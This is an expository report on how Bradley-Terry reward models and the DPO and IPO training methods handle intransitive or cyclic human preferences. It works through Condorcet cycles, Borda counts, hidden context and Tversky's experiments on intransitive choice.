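# Scalar reward models and the transitivity of trained preferences

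## What do reward models learn from comparisons, and what is a transitive preference?

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score. Developers fit it to human judgments about which of two responses is better, then train a language model to write responses that score highly. Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C means also preferring A to C. Ranking responses by score always produces transitive preferences, but a person, or more easily a group, can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores with one number per response can reproduce that cycle. This report examines what happens to such judgments in training and whether the trained model's own preferences are transitive.

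*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Response A recommends an apology, a reason and a new date. Response C tells the student to use being busy as an excuse and let the professor deal with it. A labeler reads both and picks A, and the choice is stored as a prompt x, a winner y_w and a loser y_l. The record doesn't include how much better A was, why, or who chose it. A third response, B, which is not in the survey's example, could give only a new date. The three responses make three pairs, and a labeler who compares each pair might record "A over B", "B over C" and "A over C".

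### Transitive preferences and cycles

Those three records are transitive because A is preferred to B, B to C, and A to C. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), apply the same condition to a person, a group or a society. If the last record were "C over A", the three would form a cycle. Three pairs with two possible answers each give eight outcomes, of which six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish choosing between three males, uses this count as its baseline, since random choices would look transitive three times in four.

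A single chooser can produce a cycle by following a definite rule. The psychologist Amos Tversky designed gambles to expose one such rule in 1969, and Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) reuse them in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*. One set of five runs from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, in steps of 1/24 and 25 cents. Someone who ignores a 1/24 difference in probability takes the bigger prize in every neighboring pair. But the probabilities of the first and last gambles differ by 4/24, which is too much to ignore, so the same person chooses the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain cycles in human preferences generally in this way, saying that different attributes dominate different comparisons.

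Groups need no such rule. Zeng and colleagues construct three people, each with a consistent ranking, whose majority preferences form a cycle. With the letters used above:

| Labeler | Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Majority | none | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

This is a Condorcet cycle, a cycle in majority preferences that can arise even when every individual is consistent. It leaves the group without a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each other option head to head. Because each record contains the prompt, winner and loser but not the labeler's name, nobody can tell from the pooled records whether they came from three consistent people or from one person who gives each of the majority answers two times in three. A developer could restore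 a ranking by keeping only one person's labels, but that would discard two thirds of the data, and Zeng and colleagues count this waste as a reason not to assume transitivity.

### True cycles and noisy ones

People do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Tversky concluded from this, in a passage that Regenwetter and colleagues quote, that preference should be defined by probabilities of choice. Transitivity then has to be defined by rates as well, and there are several ways to do so. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of worms choosing between odors, describes the standard ones. Suppose that A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 67% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 75% of the time, the larger of the two rates. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least 67%,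 the smaller rate, and weak stochastic transitivity requires at least 50%. If A beats C 60% of the time, only weak stochastic transitivity holds, which is enough to rank the options A, B, C. If A beats C less than 50% of the time, the preferences form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

Noise alone can make transitive preferences look cyclic. Suppose A beats B with probability 3/4, B beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 6/7. These rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If each pair is compared once, with independent answers, the results show A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/7 = 1/14. The reverse cycle has the same probability, 1/4 × 1/3 × 6/7, so a single pass shows a cycle with probability 1/7 even though the underlying preference has none. Noise can also hide a true cycle. If A beats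 B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, a single pass shows a cycle only one time in three and a ranking otherwise.

A single triple of answers, cyclic or not, is therefore poor evidence about whether the underlying preference is cyclic. As the comparisons are repeated, the three estimated rates around a true cycle stay above one half, while a cycle caused by noise disappears.

Even then, the cycle may not mean that any one person's preferences are intransitive at a given moment. A person may hold a transitive ranking at every moment but switch between rankings from day to day, just as the group in the table switches between people. Song and colleagues test for this with an inequality. If the choices come from a mixture of rankings, then for any three options, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) is at most 1. This is because any one ranking can agree with at most two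 of the three steps in a circle, so the three rates around the circle sum to at most 2. Rates of 2/3 at every step equal that limit. Rates of 70% exceed it, so no mixture of transitive rankings, whether across people or across days, could produce them. Regenwetter and colleagues considered this kind of alternative when they re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of supposedly intransitive people and animals. They argued that a claim of intransitivity in an individual needs evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, and that in 2011 unambiguous evidence was lacking.

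### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from labels to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, write it first with a positive strength π for each item:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 for A, B and C give the rates used above: 6/8 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 6/7 for A over C. Taking logarithms turns strengths into scores, and the formula into the form that language model training uses, with r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x:

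P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap of zero into a probability of one half and a large gap into a probability near one. The scores of A, B and C are now 1.79, 0.69 and 0. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to all three leaves every prediction the same.

Gaps in score add up along a chain, so odds multiply. If A is a 3-to-1 favorite over B and B is a 2-to-1 favorite over C, then A is a 6-to-1 favorite over C. This is a strong assumption. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that it implies the Bradley-Terry model by itself. Hamilton and colleagues give an equivalent condition, that for any three items a cycle in one direction must be exactly as probable as a cycle in the other. In the example above, both have probability 1/14. Under Bradley-Terry, cycles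 in the data can only be noise, and they have no favored direction. The true cycle, in which each item beats the next with probability 2/3, breaks this rule because it goes one way with probability 8/27 and the other way with probability 1/27.

The formula is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone described a comparison as a contest between two magnitudes, each with Gaussian noise added. Soon afterwards the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, working on chess, published the version that uses a ratio of strengths. Hamilton and colleagues date his paper to 1928, while *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) dates it to 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula independently in 1952. Zermelo also gave an iterative method for computing the strengths, which *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry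 model* (2026) still treats as the classical algorithm, though a slow one. Thurstone's version and Zermelo's usually fit data about equally well, but they differ in the shape of the noise. The logistic formula follows exactly if each score receives independent noise from a Gumbel distribution and the higher total wins.

Chess players have one strength each, which a statistician can look up in a table. A reward model has to score text that no labeler has ever seen, so it is a neural network that computes r(x, y) from the prompt and the response. Developers fit its parameters φ by minimizing the average, over the labels, of

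loss(φ) = −log σ( r(x, y_w; φ) − r(x, y_l; φ) )

This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under Bradley-Terry. When the winner's score is 1.10 above the loser's, the model's probability for the label is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. If the label had gone the other way, the loss would be 1.39. Each training step raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and the change is larger when the model gave the label a lower probability. If 75 labels out of 100 favor A over B and nothing else constrains the two scores, the gap settles at 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. If all 100 favor A, no finite gap minimizes the loss, so the gap keeps growing as training continues.

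### From scores to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the scores to change the language model. It comes more from robotics and control than from chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two independent 2011 proposals for learning behavior from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. A 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, now a standard citation for RLHF, still used the older name, preference-based reinforcement learning.

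For language models the method has two stages. Developers first fit the reward model, as above. They then adjust the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses to each prompt, so as to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the expected reward of a response drawn from the policy. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the model from which preference training starts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy shifts probability to responses that the reference model would rarely write. The constant β sets how heavily the penalty counts. Raheja and Pochhi also include an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning on example answers,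 which usually produces the reference model. According to them, the penalty keeps the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model and preserves some variety in the responses.

The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp( r(x, y) / β ) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the student's prompt had only the responses A, B and C, with equal reference probabilities, then β = 1 would give them probabilities of 67%, 22% and 11%. Halving β would give 88%, 10% and 2%. Real prompts have too many possible responses to compute this sum, so developers approximate the best policy with reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO).

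Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to an implicit reward, β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), and needs no reinforcement learning or new responses from the policy during training.

Both methods remain central in Zeng and colleagues' 2026 account, and their standard forms are based on the Bradley-Terry model. Today, reward can also come from sources other than preference labels. For mathematics and code, developers can often check whether an answer is right and reward that directly, so comparisons matter most where no such check exists.

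### Feedback, scores and choices

"Are the model's preferences transitive?" is an ambiguous question because training involves preferences in more than one place. Labelers express preferences when they choose between pairs of responses. Whether these choices contain cycles depends on the people, the prompts and how the labels are pooled, and only data can settle it. The reward model's scores also express preferences, but these are transitive by construction, whatever the labels looked like, because giving each response one number always puts the responses in order, with ties at most.

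The trained model's elicited choices are what it picks when a prompt asks it to choose between two options. Song and colleagues collect these by showing a model two gambles, A and B, numbered 1 and 2, and recording the probability it assigns to each numeral as the next token. They rescale the two probabilities to sum to one, repeat with the gambles in the opposite order, and average the results. The average is the rate at which the model chooses A over B. They then test these rates for weak stochastic transitivity and apply stricter tests.

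The reward model takes no part in that measurement. It rated A, B and C as replies to the student, whereas the measurement uses a new prompt for each pair, asking "which of these two is better?" with "1" and "2" as the possible answers. Song and colleagues could also get choice rates by asking the same questions of base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction or preference training. If a model's choice rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, some utility function puts the options in the same order as its choices. That function summarizes the choices. It need not match the scores of any reward model, and base models are trained without one.

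## Why can a single score not represent a cycle, and what does it learn instead?

Suppose labelers compare the three replies to the student many times. They prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The three rates sum to 2.1, but a mixture of consistent rankings can give at most 2, so either some labelers are inconsistent or different people judged different pairs. The calculations below use only the rates, so they are the same in both cases. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these labels has to give each reply a single number.

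### Log-odds along a chain

If A beats B with probability p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate of 50% has log-odds of zero, and swapping the two options changes the sign. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B equal the score gap r(A) − r(B). For three responses this gives

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] = r(A) − r(C) = log-odds(A over C)

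When the log-odds of A over B and of B over C are added, B's score cancels, leaving A's score minus C's. The log-odds of C over A are the negative of that difference, so the three log-odds around the cycle must sum to zero. The same is true for cycles of any length. In the example, the log-odds are 2.197, 0.405 and 0.405, which sum to about 3.01. The proof holds however the scores are computed, so a larger network or more labels would not help.

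This condition is stricter than transitivity. Take the rates from the earlier example, where A beats B 3/4 of the time and B beats C 2/3 of the time, and vary the rate for A over C:

| A over C | Do the majorities form a cycle? | Can Bradley-Terry scores match all three rates? |
|---|---|---|
| 86% (6/7) | No | Yes |
| 80% | No | No |
| 60% | No | No |
| 40% | Yes | No |

A rate of 80% satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity, but the only rate Bradley-Terry scores can match is 6/7. A reward model can therefore get the rates wrong even when the preferences contain no cycle. Scores could still put the responses in the order that the majorities support in the two middle rows, but not in the last row.

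### When scores can match the majorities

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that for any set of three or more responses with no exact ties, some reward captures people's preferences if and only if the set contains no Condorcet cycle. A reward captures the preferences if r(y) > r(y′) whenever more than half of people prefer y to y′. This is a weaker requirement than Bradley-Terry's because the size of the gap doesn't matter.

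Scores put responses in order, so no score can represent a cycle. Conversely, if there are no cycles and no ties, we can construct a score that represents the preferences. We start at any response and repeatedly move to one that beats it. We can't return to an earlier response, because that would complete a cycle, and the number of responses is finite, so we must eventually reach one that nothing beats. Since there are no ties, this response beats all the others. We give it the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

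Liu and colleagues also show that checking triples is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose that y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, y₃ beats y₄ and y₄ beats y₁. If y₃ beats y₁, then y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle of three. If y₁ beats y₃, then y₁, y₃ and y₄ form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three. An exact tie between y₁ and y₃ would block the step, which is one reason to exclude ties. Ties cannot occur when an odd number of labelers each rank all the responses.

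This result differs from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that with three or more options, no rule for combining voters' rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Liu and colleagues take the majority preferences as given and ask only whether scores can reproduce them. How often real feedback contains cycles is a separate, empirical question.

### The same constraint in DPO

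DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the DPO loss from the RLHF objective, and that derivation shows why the problem remains.

The best policy under that objective has the form given earlier. Call it π_r, and write Z(x) for the sum that rescales its probabilities:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

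To confirm that no policy does better, rewrite the objective for any policy π as

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π_r )

The policy appears only in the last term. That term is zero when π equals π_r and negative otherwise. Taking logarithms in the formula for π_r and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Developers cannot compute Z(x), but they don't need to. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same β · log Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy they are training, π, in place of π_r and get the DPO loss:

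loss(π) = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of r. The implicit reward is also one number per response. If s(A), s(B) and s(C) are the implicit rewards of the three replies, the gaps s(A) − s(B), s(B) − s(C) and s(C) − s(A) sum to zero for every policy, so no setting of the language model's weights can make all three predicted rates exceed one half.

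Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as equivalent to fitting a reparametrized Bradley-Terry model, and they prove that the reparametrization loses no generality. Two rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, every reward is equivalent in this sense to the implicit reward of some policy, so DPO can fit the same preferences as a Bradley-Terry reward model. Raheja and Pochhi identify two approximations in RLHF, which are replacing pairwise preferences with pointwise rewards and relying on the reward model to generalize to new responses. They conclude that DPO removes the reliance on a separate reward model but still uses pointwise rewards.

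### What the fit does with a cycle

Since no scores can match the cycle, training finds the scores with the lowest average loss. Assume that labelers compare all three pairs equally often, and that the scores of A, B and C can vary freely. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For A this means

σ( r(A) − r(B) ) + σ( r(A) − r(C) ) = 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3

The right side is the number of wins A would average if labelers compared it once with B and once with C, and the left side is the model's prediction of that number. The corresponding totals are 0.7 for B and 1.0 for C, and the fitted scores have to match all three totals. The solution is 0.417 for A, 0 for C and −0.417 for B, up to a constant added to all of them, so the model ranks the replies A, C, B.

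| Pair | Labelers | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The model predicts the wrong majority for two of the three pairs. It underestimates the win rates of A over B, B over C, and C over A by 20 percentage points each. The errors are equal because the model's predicted total wins for each option must match the actual total. If it predicts too few wins for A over B, it must predict equally many extra wins for A over C. The same argument applies to B and C. The scores therefore preserve the differences in total wins but lose the cyclic part of the preference.

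Any ranking of a cycle must contradict at least one majority, but the fitted ranking contradicts two. The rankings A, B, C and C, A, B each contradict only one, and each would agree with 63% of the labels, compared with 57% for the fitted ranking. Training chooses neither, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the predicted probabilities, not on how many majorities the ranking matches. B loses to A so often that it has the fewest wins overall, so the loss is smallest with B at the bottom, even though most labelers prefer B to C.

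A policy trained on this reward would learn the same ranking. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the optimal policy chooses A 48% of the time, C 31% and B 21%. As β shrinks, the probability of A approaches 100%, even though labelers prefer C to A 60% of the time. DPO leads to the same policy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policies even when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit the data perfectly.

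In a symmetric cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equally often, say two times in three. Each response's win rates against the other two then add up to 1.0, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. It would learn the same scores from labelers who chose by flipping a coin. A policy trained on these equal scores keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the three responses.

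### The Borda count

After Bradley-Terry training, a response with a higher score always has more total wins. Raising a response's score raises its predicted rate of winning against every other response, and therefore its predicted total wins, and training matches these predicted totals to the actual ones.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) state this as a theorem about the Borda count, which is an option's average win rate against the other options. In the running example, A has a Borda count of 0.65, C has 0.50 and B has 0.35. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value. It also adds a small penalty on large scores, so that the loss has a minimum even when one response always wins. A real reward model meets none of these conditions exactly, because it must score many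 responses with one set of weights and learns from a limited number of labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar earlier results.

The name comes from elections. Under the Borda rule, voters rank the candidates, each candidate gets points for its position on each ballot, and the one with the most points wins. A candidate's point total is this same quantity on a different scale. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that a developer who trains on preferences is using a voting rule, even when intending to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

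The Borda count can also disagree with majorities that contain no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, the majorities rank the responses A, B, C, and by Liu and colleagues' theorem some reward captures that ranking. But B's wide margin over C outweighs its narrow deficit against A. The total wins are 1.10 for A, 1.40 for B and 0.50 for C, so Bradley-Terry training doesn't find that reward and puts B first instead.

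A cycle need not affect the top of the ranking. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which y₄ beats the other three 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, while the other three form a cycle. The win rates sum to 1.56 for y₄ and to 1.52, 1.48 and 1.44 for the rest. A Bradley-Terry fit would put y₄, the Condorcet winner, first and make its ranking mistakes lower down. A developer who cares mainly about the best response would lose little here, but would lose more in the running example, where the cycle includes every option.

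### Why people disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues are more concerned with disagreement in general than with cycles. They study hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity, the day of the week, or the instructions the labeler was following. Hidden context can produce cycles, as with the three people in the earlier table, but it can also distort a reward without producing any.

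The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Reading about the grant is a small nuisance to them, but the information could determine whether a low-income student can afford college. Each comparison records only which reply a person chose, so the small nuisance and the large benefit count equally. The fitted reward is therefore higher for replies that leave the grant out, although including it would do more good on average.

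A synthetic experiment in the same work shows how much the Borda count and average utility can differ. The options are numbers between 0 and 1. An option a below 0.8 has utility a for everyone, while an option a of 0.8 or more has utility 2a for half of the population and zero for the other half. The average utility is a in both cases, so a ranking by average utility would place 0.9 above 0.7. But the Borda count is 0.8 for 0.7 and only 0.5 for 0.9, because half of the population ranks 0.9 below almost everything else. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model on these comparisons, its scores closely followed the Borda count, not the average utility.

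They also tested real feedback with two criteria mixed together. Half of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset record which response is more helpful, and the other half which is more harmless. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on the full dataset. They then gave each model pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher for 52.4% of prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. One would expect this result if a single score averages over the two criteria, although the experiment did not measure Borda counts directly.

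Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting such mixtures by giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. One version of their method uses normal distributions, which cannot represent a cycle because the response with the higher mean wins more than half the time. The other version allows any set of probabilities over a fixed list of scores, and this can produce a cycle. For example, suppose A scores 2, 4 or 9, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7, with each response's three scores equally likely and independent of the other responses' scores. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. However, the method was not designed to represent cycles, and when the researchers used it to choose between responses, they reduced each distribution to one number near its lower end, which again produces a ranking.

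### Which pairs labelers compare

The fitted ranking depends on how often labelers compare each pair of responses as well as on which response they prefer, because each pair counts in proportion to its frequency. This makes little difference when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. The same scores then fit every pair, and with enough data any set of comparisons that links all the responses will recover them. When the preferences form a cycle, no single set of scores fits every pair, so changing the frequencies can change the ranking.

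If one pair is missing from the running example, the two remaining rates determine two score gaps. The model can match both gaps exactly, and adding them gives a prediction for the missing pair.

| Pairs compared | Fitted ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | A, C, B | none missing | none missing |
| All but A and B | B, C, A | A over B 31% | 90% |
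| All but B and C | C, A, B | B over C 7% | 60% |
| All but C and A | A, B, C | C over A 7% | 60% |

The four sets of comparisons lead to four different rankings, even though no labeler changes an answer. In the last three rows, the model fits its training data perfectly, so the problem doesn't show up in the training loss and would appear only in comparisons of the missing pair.

Smaller imbalances can also change the ranking. Suppose a language model produces A and B equally often and C more often, and labelers compare pairs drawn from its output. When C is exactly four times as common as A or B, the three fitted scores are equal. When C is more common than that, the ranking reverses to B, C, A because most comparisons then involve C. B usually beats C, C usually beats A, and A's lopsided victories over B are too rare to offset these results.

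Uneven sampling is normal. In the standard DPO procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both responses in a pair come from the reference model, so labelers see its common responses most often. Rewordings have a similar effect. If the model writes C in five slightly different ways that labelers treat alike, and labelers compare all the texts equally often, the total wins again favor B over C and C over A. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) also examines what Bradley-Terry training recovers when the data don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, and starts from the distribution of the comparison data instead of assuming a true score. It finds that the efficiency of learning depends on the margins between paired responses and on how well the comparisons connect the responses to each other.

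### Richer representations

So far the scores could vary freely. A real reward model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes the score from it with a small final layer, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines how the choice of embedding interacts with cycles.

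They measure excess loss, the difference between the reward model's loss and the lowest loss that any predictor could reach by knowing the true rate for every pair. They prove that it splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss is the information lost when the embedding merges responses that people treat differently. It is measured as the KL divergence between each pair's true rate and the average rate over all pairs with the same embeddings. The agreement cost is the remaining KL divergence, between these averages and the rates that the scores predict.

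In the running example, A and C both offer the professor a reason and B does not. An embedding that recorded only whether a reply gives a reason would merge A and C. Against B, the merged pair has an average rate of 65%, halfway between A's 90% and C's 40%. One score gap can match that rate exactly, so the cycle disappears from view. The excess loss per comparison, for three embeddings and the best scores each one allows, is:

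| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges all three replies | 0.136 | 0 | 0.136 |
| Merges A and C | 0.106 | 0 | 0.106 |
| Separates all three | 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

A richer embedding removes the embedding loss but exposes the cycle, which then produces an agreement cost. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agreement cost that grows with the square of the sum of the log-odds around each circle. That sum is zero when Bradley-Terry holds. It is 3.01 in the running example and 3 · log 2, or about 2.08, in the symmetric cycle they use as an illustration.

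Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest representation can be worse than a medium-sized one, and in their experiments the total excess loss is often lowest at an intermediate size. The decomposition alone doesn't imply this. If a finer embedding keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, the final layer can reproduce the coarser model by giving equal scores to cases that only the finer embedding separates. The lowest achievable total on the same comparisons therefore cannot rise as the embedding gets finer, and in the table it falls at every step. Something else must also contribute to an intermediate minimum, such as limits on the final layer, imperfect training, or embeddings that do not strictly refine one another. It is safer to conclude that a better representation cannot remove the agreement cost, and that a growing agreement cost does not indicate a worse model.

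Dong and colleagues show that the same limits apply to DPO by extending both the decomposition and the cycle-based bound to its implicit reward. They compared explicit and implicit rewards on synthetic data, people's ratings of jokes and their rankings of types of sushi. In each case, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding grew. Jokes and types of sushi are much simpler than chatbot responses, though the researchers also used MT-Bench, a dataset of human judgments of chatbot dialogues.

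Developers usually train the embedding and the final layer together. Dong and colleagues analyze a version of this in which each round also shifts the responses toward those with higher rewards. They show that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from round to round. The process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward.

### What IPO drops and what it keeps

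Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives up the Bradley-Terry assumption. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive it from a general objective in which the policy produces a response y and a fixed distribution μ produces a rival response y′:

maximize E[ Ψ( P(y preferred to y′) ) ] − τ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here μ is the distribution that produced the responses labelers compared, τ plays the role of β, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ converts a probability into log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. In IPO, Ψ is the identity function, so the policy maximizes its win rate against μ minus the penalty.

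The main motive for the change was to reduce overfitting. On the log-odds scale, raising a win rate from 99.0% to 99.3% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. If every label favors one response over another, the Bradley-Terry gap is infinite, and the best policy gives the loser a probability of zero however large β is. This happens easily with few labels, since a response that people prefer 80% of the time may win all three of its recorded comparisons. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF overfits less than DPO because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. IPO uses the win rates themselves, which lie between 0 and 1, so the log-ratios of any two responses can differ by at most 1/τ and the penalty keeps its effect.

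IPO needs no model of how scores produce choices. The best policy satisfies

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = w(y) / τ + a constant for each prompt

where w(y) is the average rate at which people prefer y to a response drawn from μ. This quantity exists whether or not the preferences are transitive. In practice developers do not have to estimate it. They minimize a squared loss on individual labels, which in Raheja and Pochhi's version moves the gap between the winner's and loser's implicit rewards toward a fixed target of 1. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap grows.

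But w(y) is still one number per response. In the running example, with μ uniform over the three replies and a reply counted as winning half the time against itself, w is 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so the ranking is again A, C, B. With equal reference probabilities and τ = 0.1, the policy produces A 67% of the time, C 24% and B 9%, although most labelers prefer C to A and B to C.

IPO agrees with DPO because, when both responses in each pair come independently from μ, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores reproduce each response's win rate against μ and therefore rank the responses by w. In this idealized setting, with unlimited data and freely varying scores, DPO and IPO can space the responses differently but always rank them the same way. IPO's result also depends on how responses are sampled. If C is four times as common in μ as A or B, all three values of w are 0.5, and IPO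 leaves the relative probabilities of the three responses as they were in the reference model.

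## How often does preference feedback contain cycles?

There is little direct evidence about how often real feedback contains cycles, and how much the cyclic examples matter in practice depends on that frequency. Psychologists have looked for cycles in individual people's preferences since the 1950s, but with gambles and college applicants instead of chatbot responses. Theorems about group preferences show that cycles are almost certain under some assumptions and impossible under others. Most preference datasets use a format that cannot contain a cycle, and the available counts of cycles come from AI models acting as judges.

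### One person choosing repeatedly

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, drew on experiments and theory to argue that in many economic situations no utility function fits people's preferences, even approximately. In studies like his, researchers typically had many respondents compare each pair once and then counted the cyclic triples, as Regenwetter and colleagues explain in *Transitivity of preferences*. Such counts are hard to interpret because one answer per pair doesn't show whether the respondent made a mistake or expressed a real preference. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, listed May's experiment with six others and concluded that none had detected a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

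Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce cycles reliably, and under what conditions, not whether people are transitive in general. His main experiment used the five gambles described earlier, labeled a (the $5.00 prize) to e (the $4.00 prize). He printed the payoffs as numbers but drew the probabilities as black sectors on a disc, so that small differences in probability were hard to judge. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who usually chose the higher payoff between neighboring gambles but the better odds between a and e. Those eight returned once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair 20 times, with unrelated gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember.

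Six of the eight students had a cycle in their majority choices, and for five of them Tversky rejected weak stochastic transitivity at the 5% level. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. All the violations went in the direction Tversky had predicted, whereas random errors would have gone in both directions. In an interview, another student described the rule of ignoring small differences almost exactly. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

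In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky selected 15 of the students and built new sets of applicants around the smallest difference in ability that each student seemed to act on. These students judged each pair three times, and 30.7% of the triples were cyclic. If their underlying preferences had satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, the expected share from noise alone would have been 19.9%.

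These rates are weak evidence of how common cycles are, because Tversky chose both the people and the options to produce them. Fewer students passed the screening test when he changed the gambles. In a separate group of 36, 13 passed with the original gambles, six with wider gaps in probability, and eight with narrower gaps in payoff.

Regenwetter and colleagues question whether even the selected students had intransitive preferences, because a person who switches between rankings can also produce a majority cycle. In their example, a professor teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets a student at the place nearest to where she has just taught, so her ranking of the places changes daily. Conversely, someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% has majority choices that form a ranking, but switching between rankings could not produce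 these rates, because they violate the inequality given earlier. Majority cycles are therefore a poor test of whether a person's preferences are transitive at each moment.

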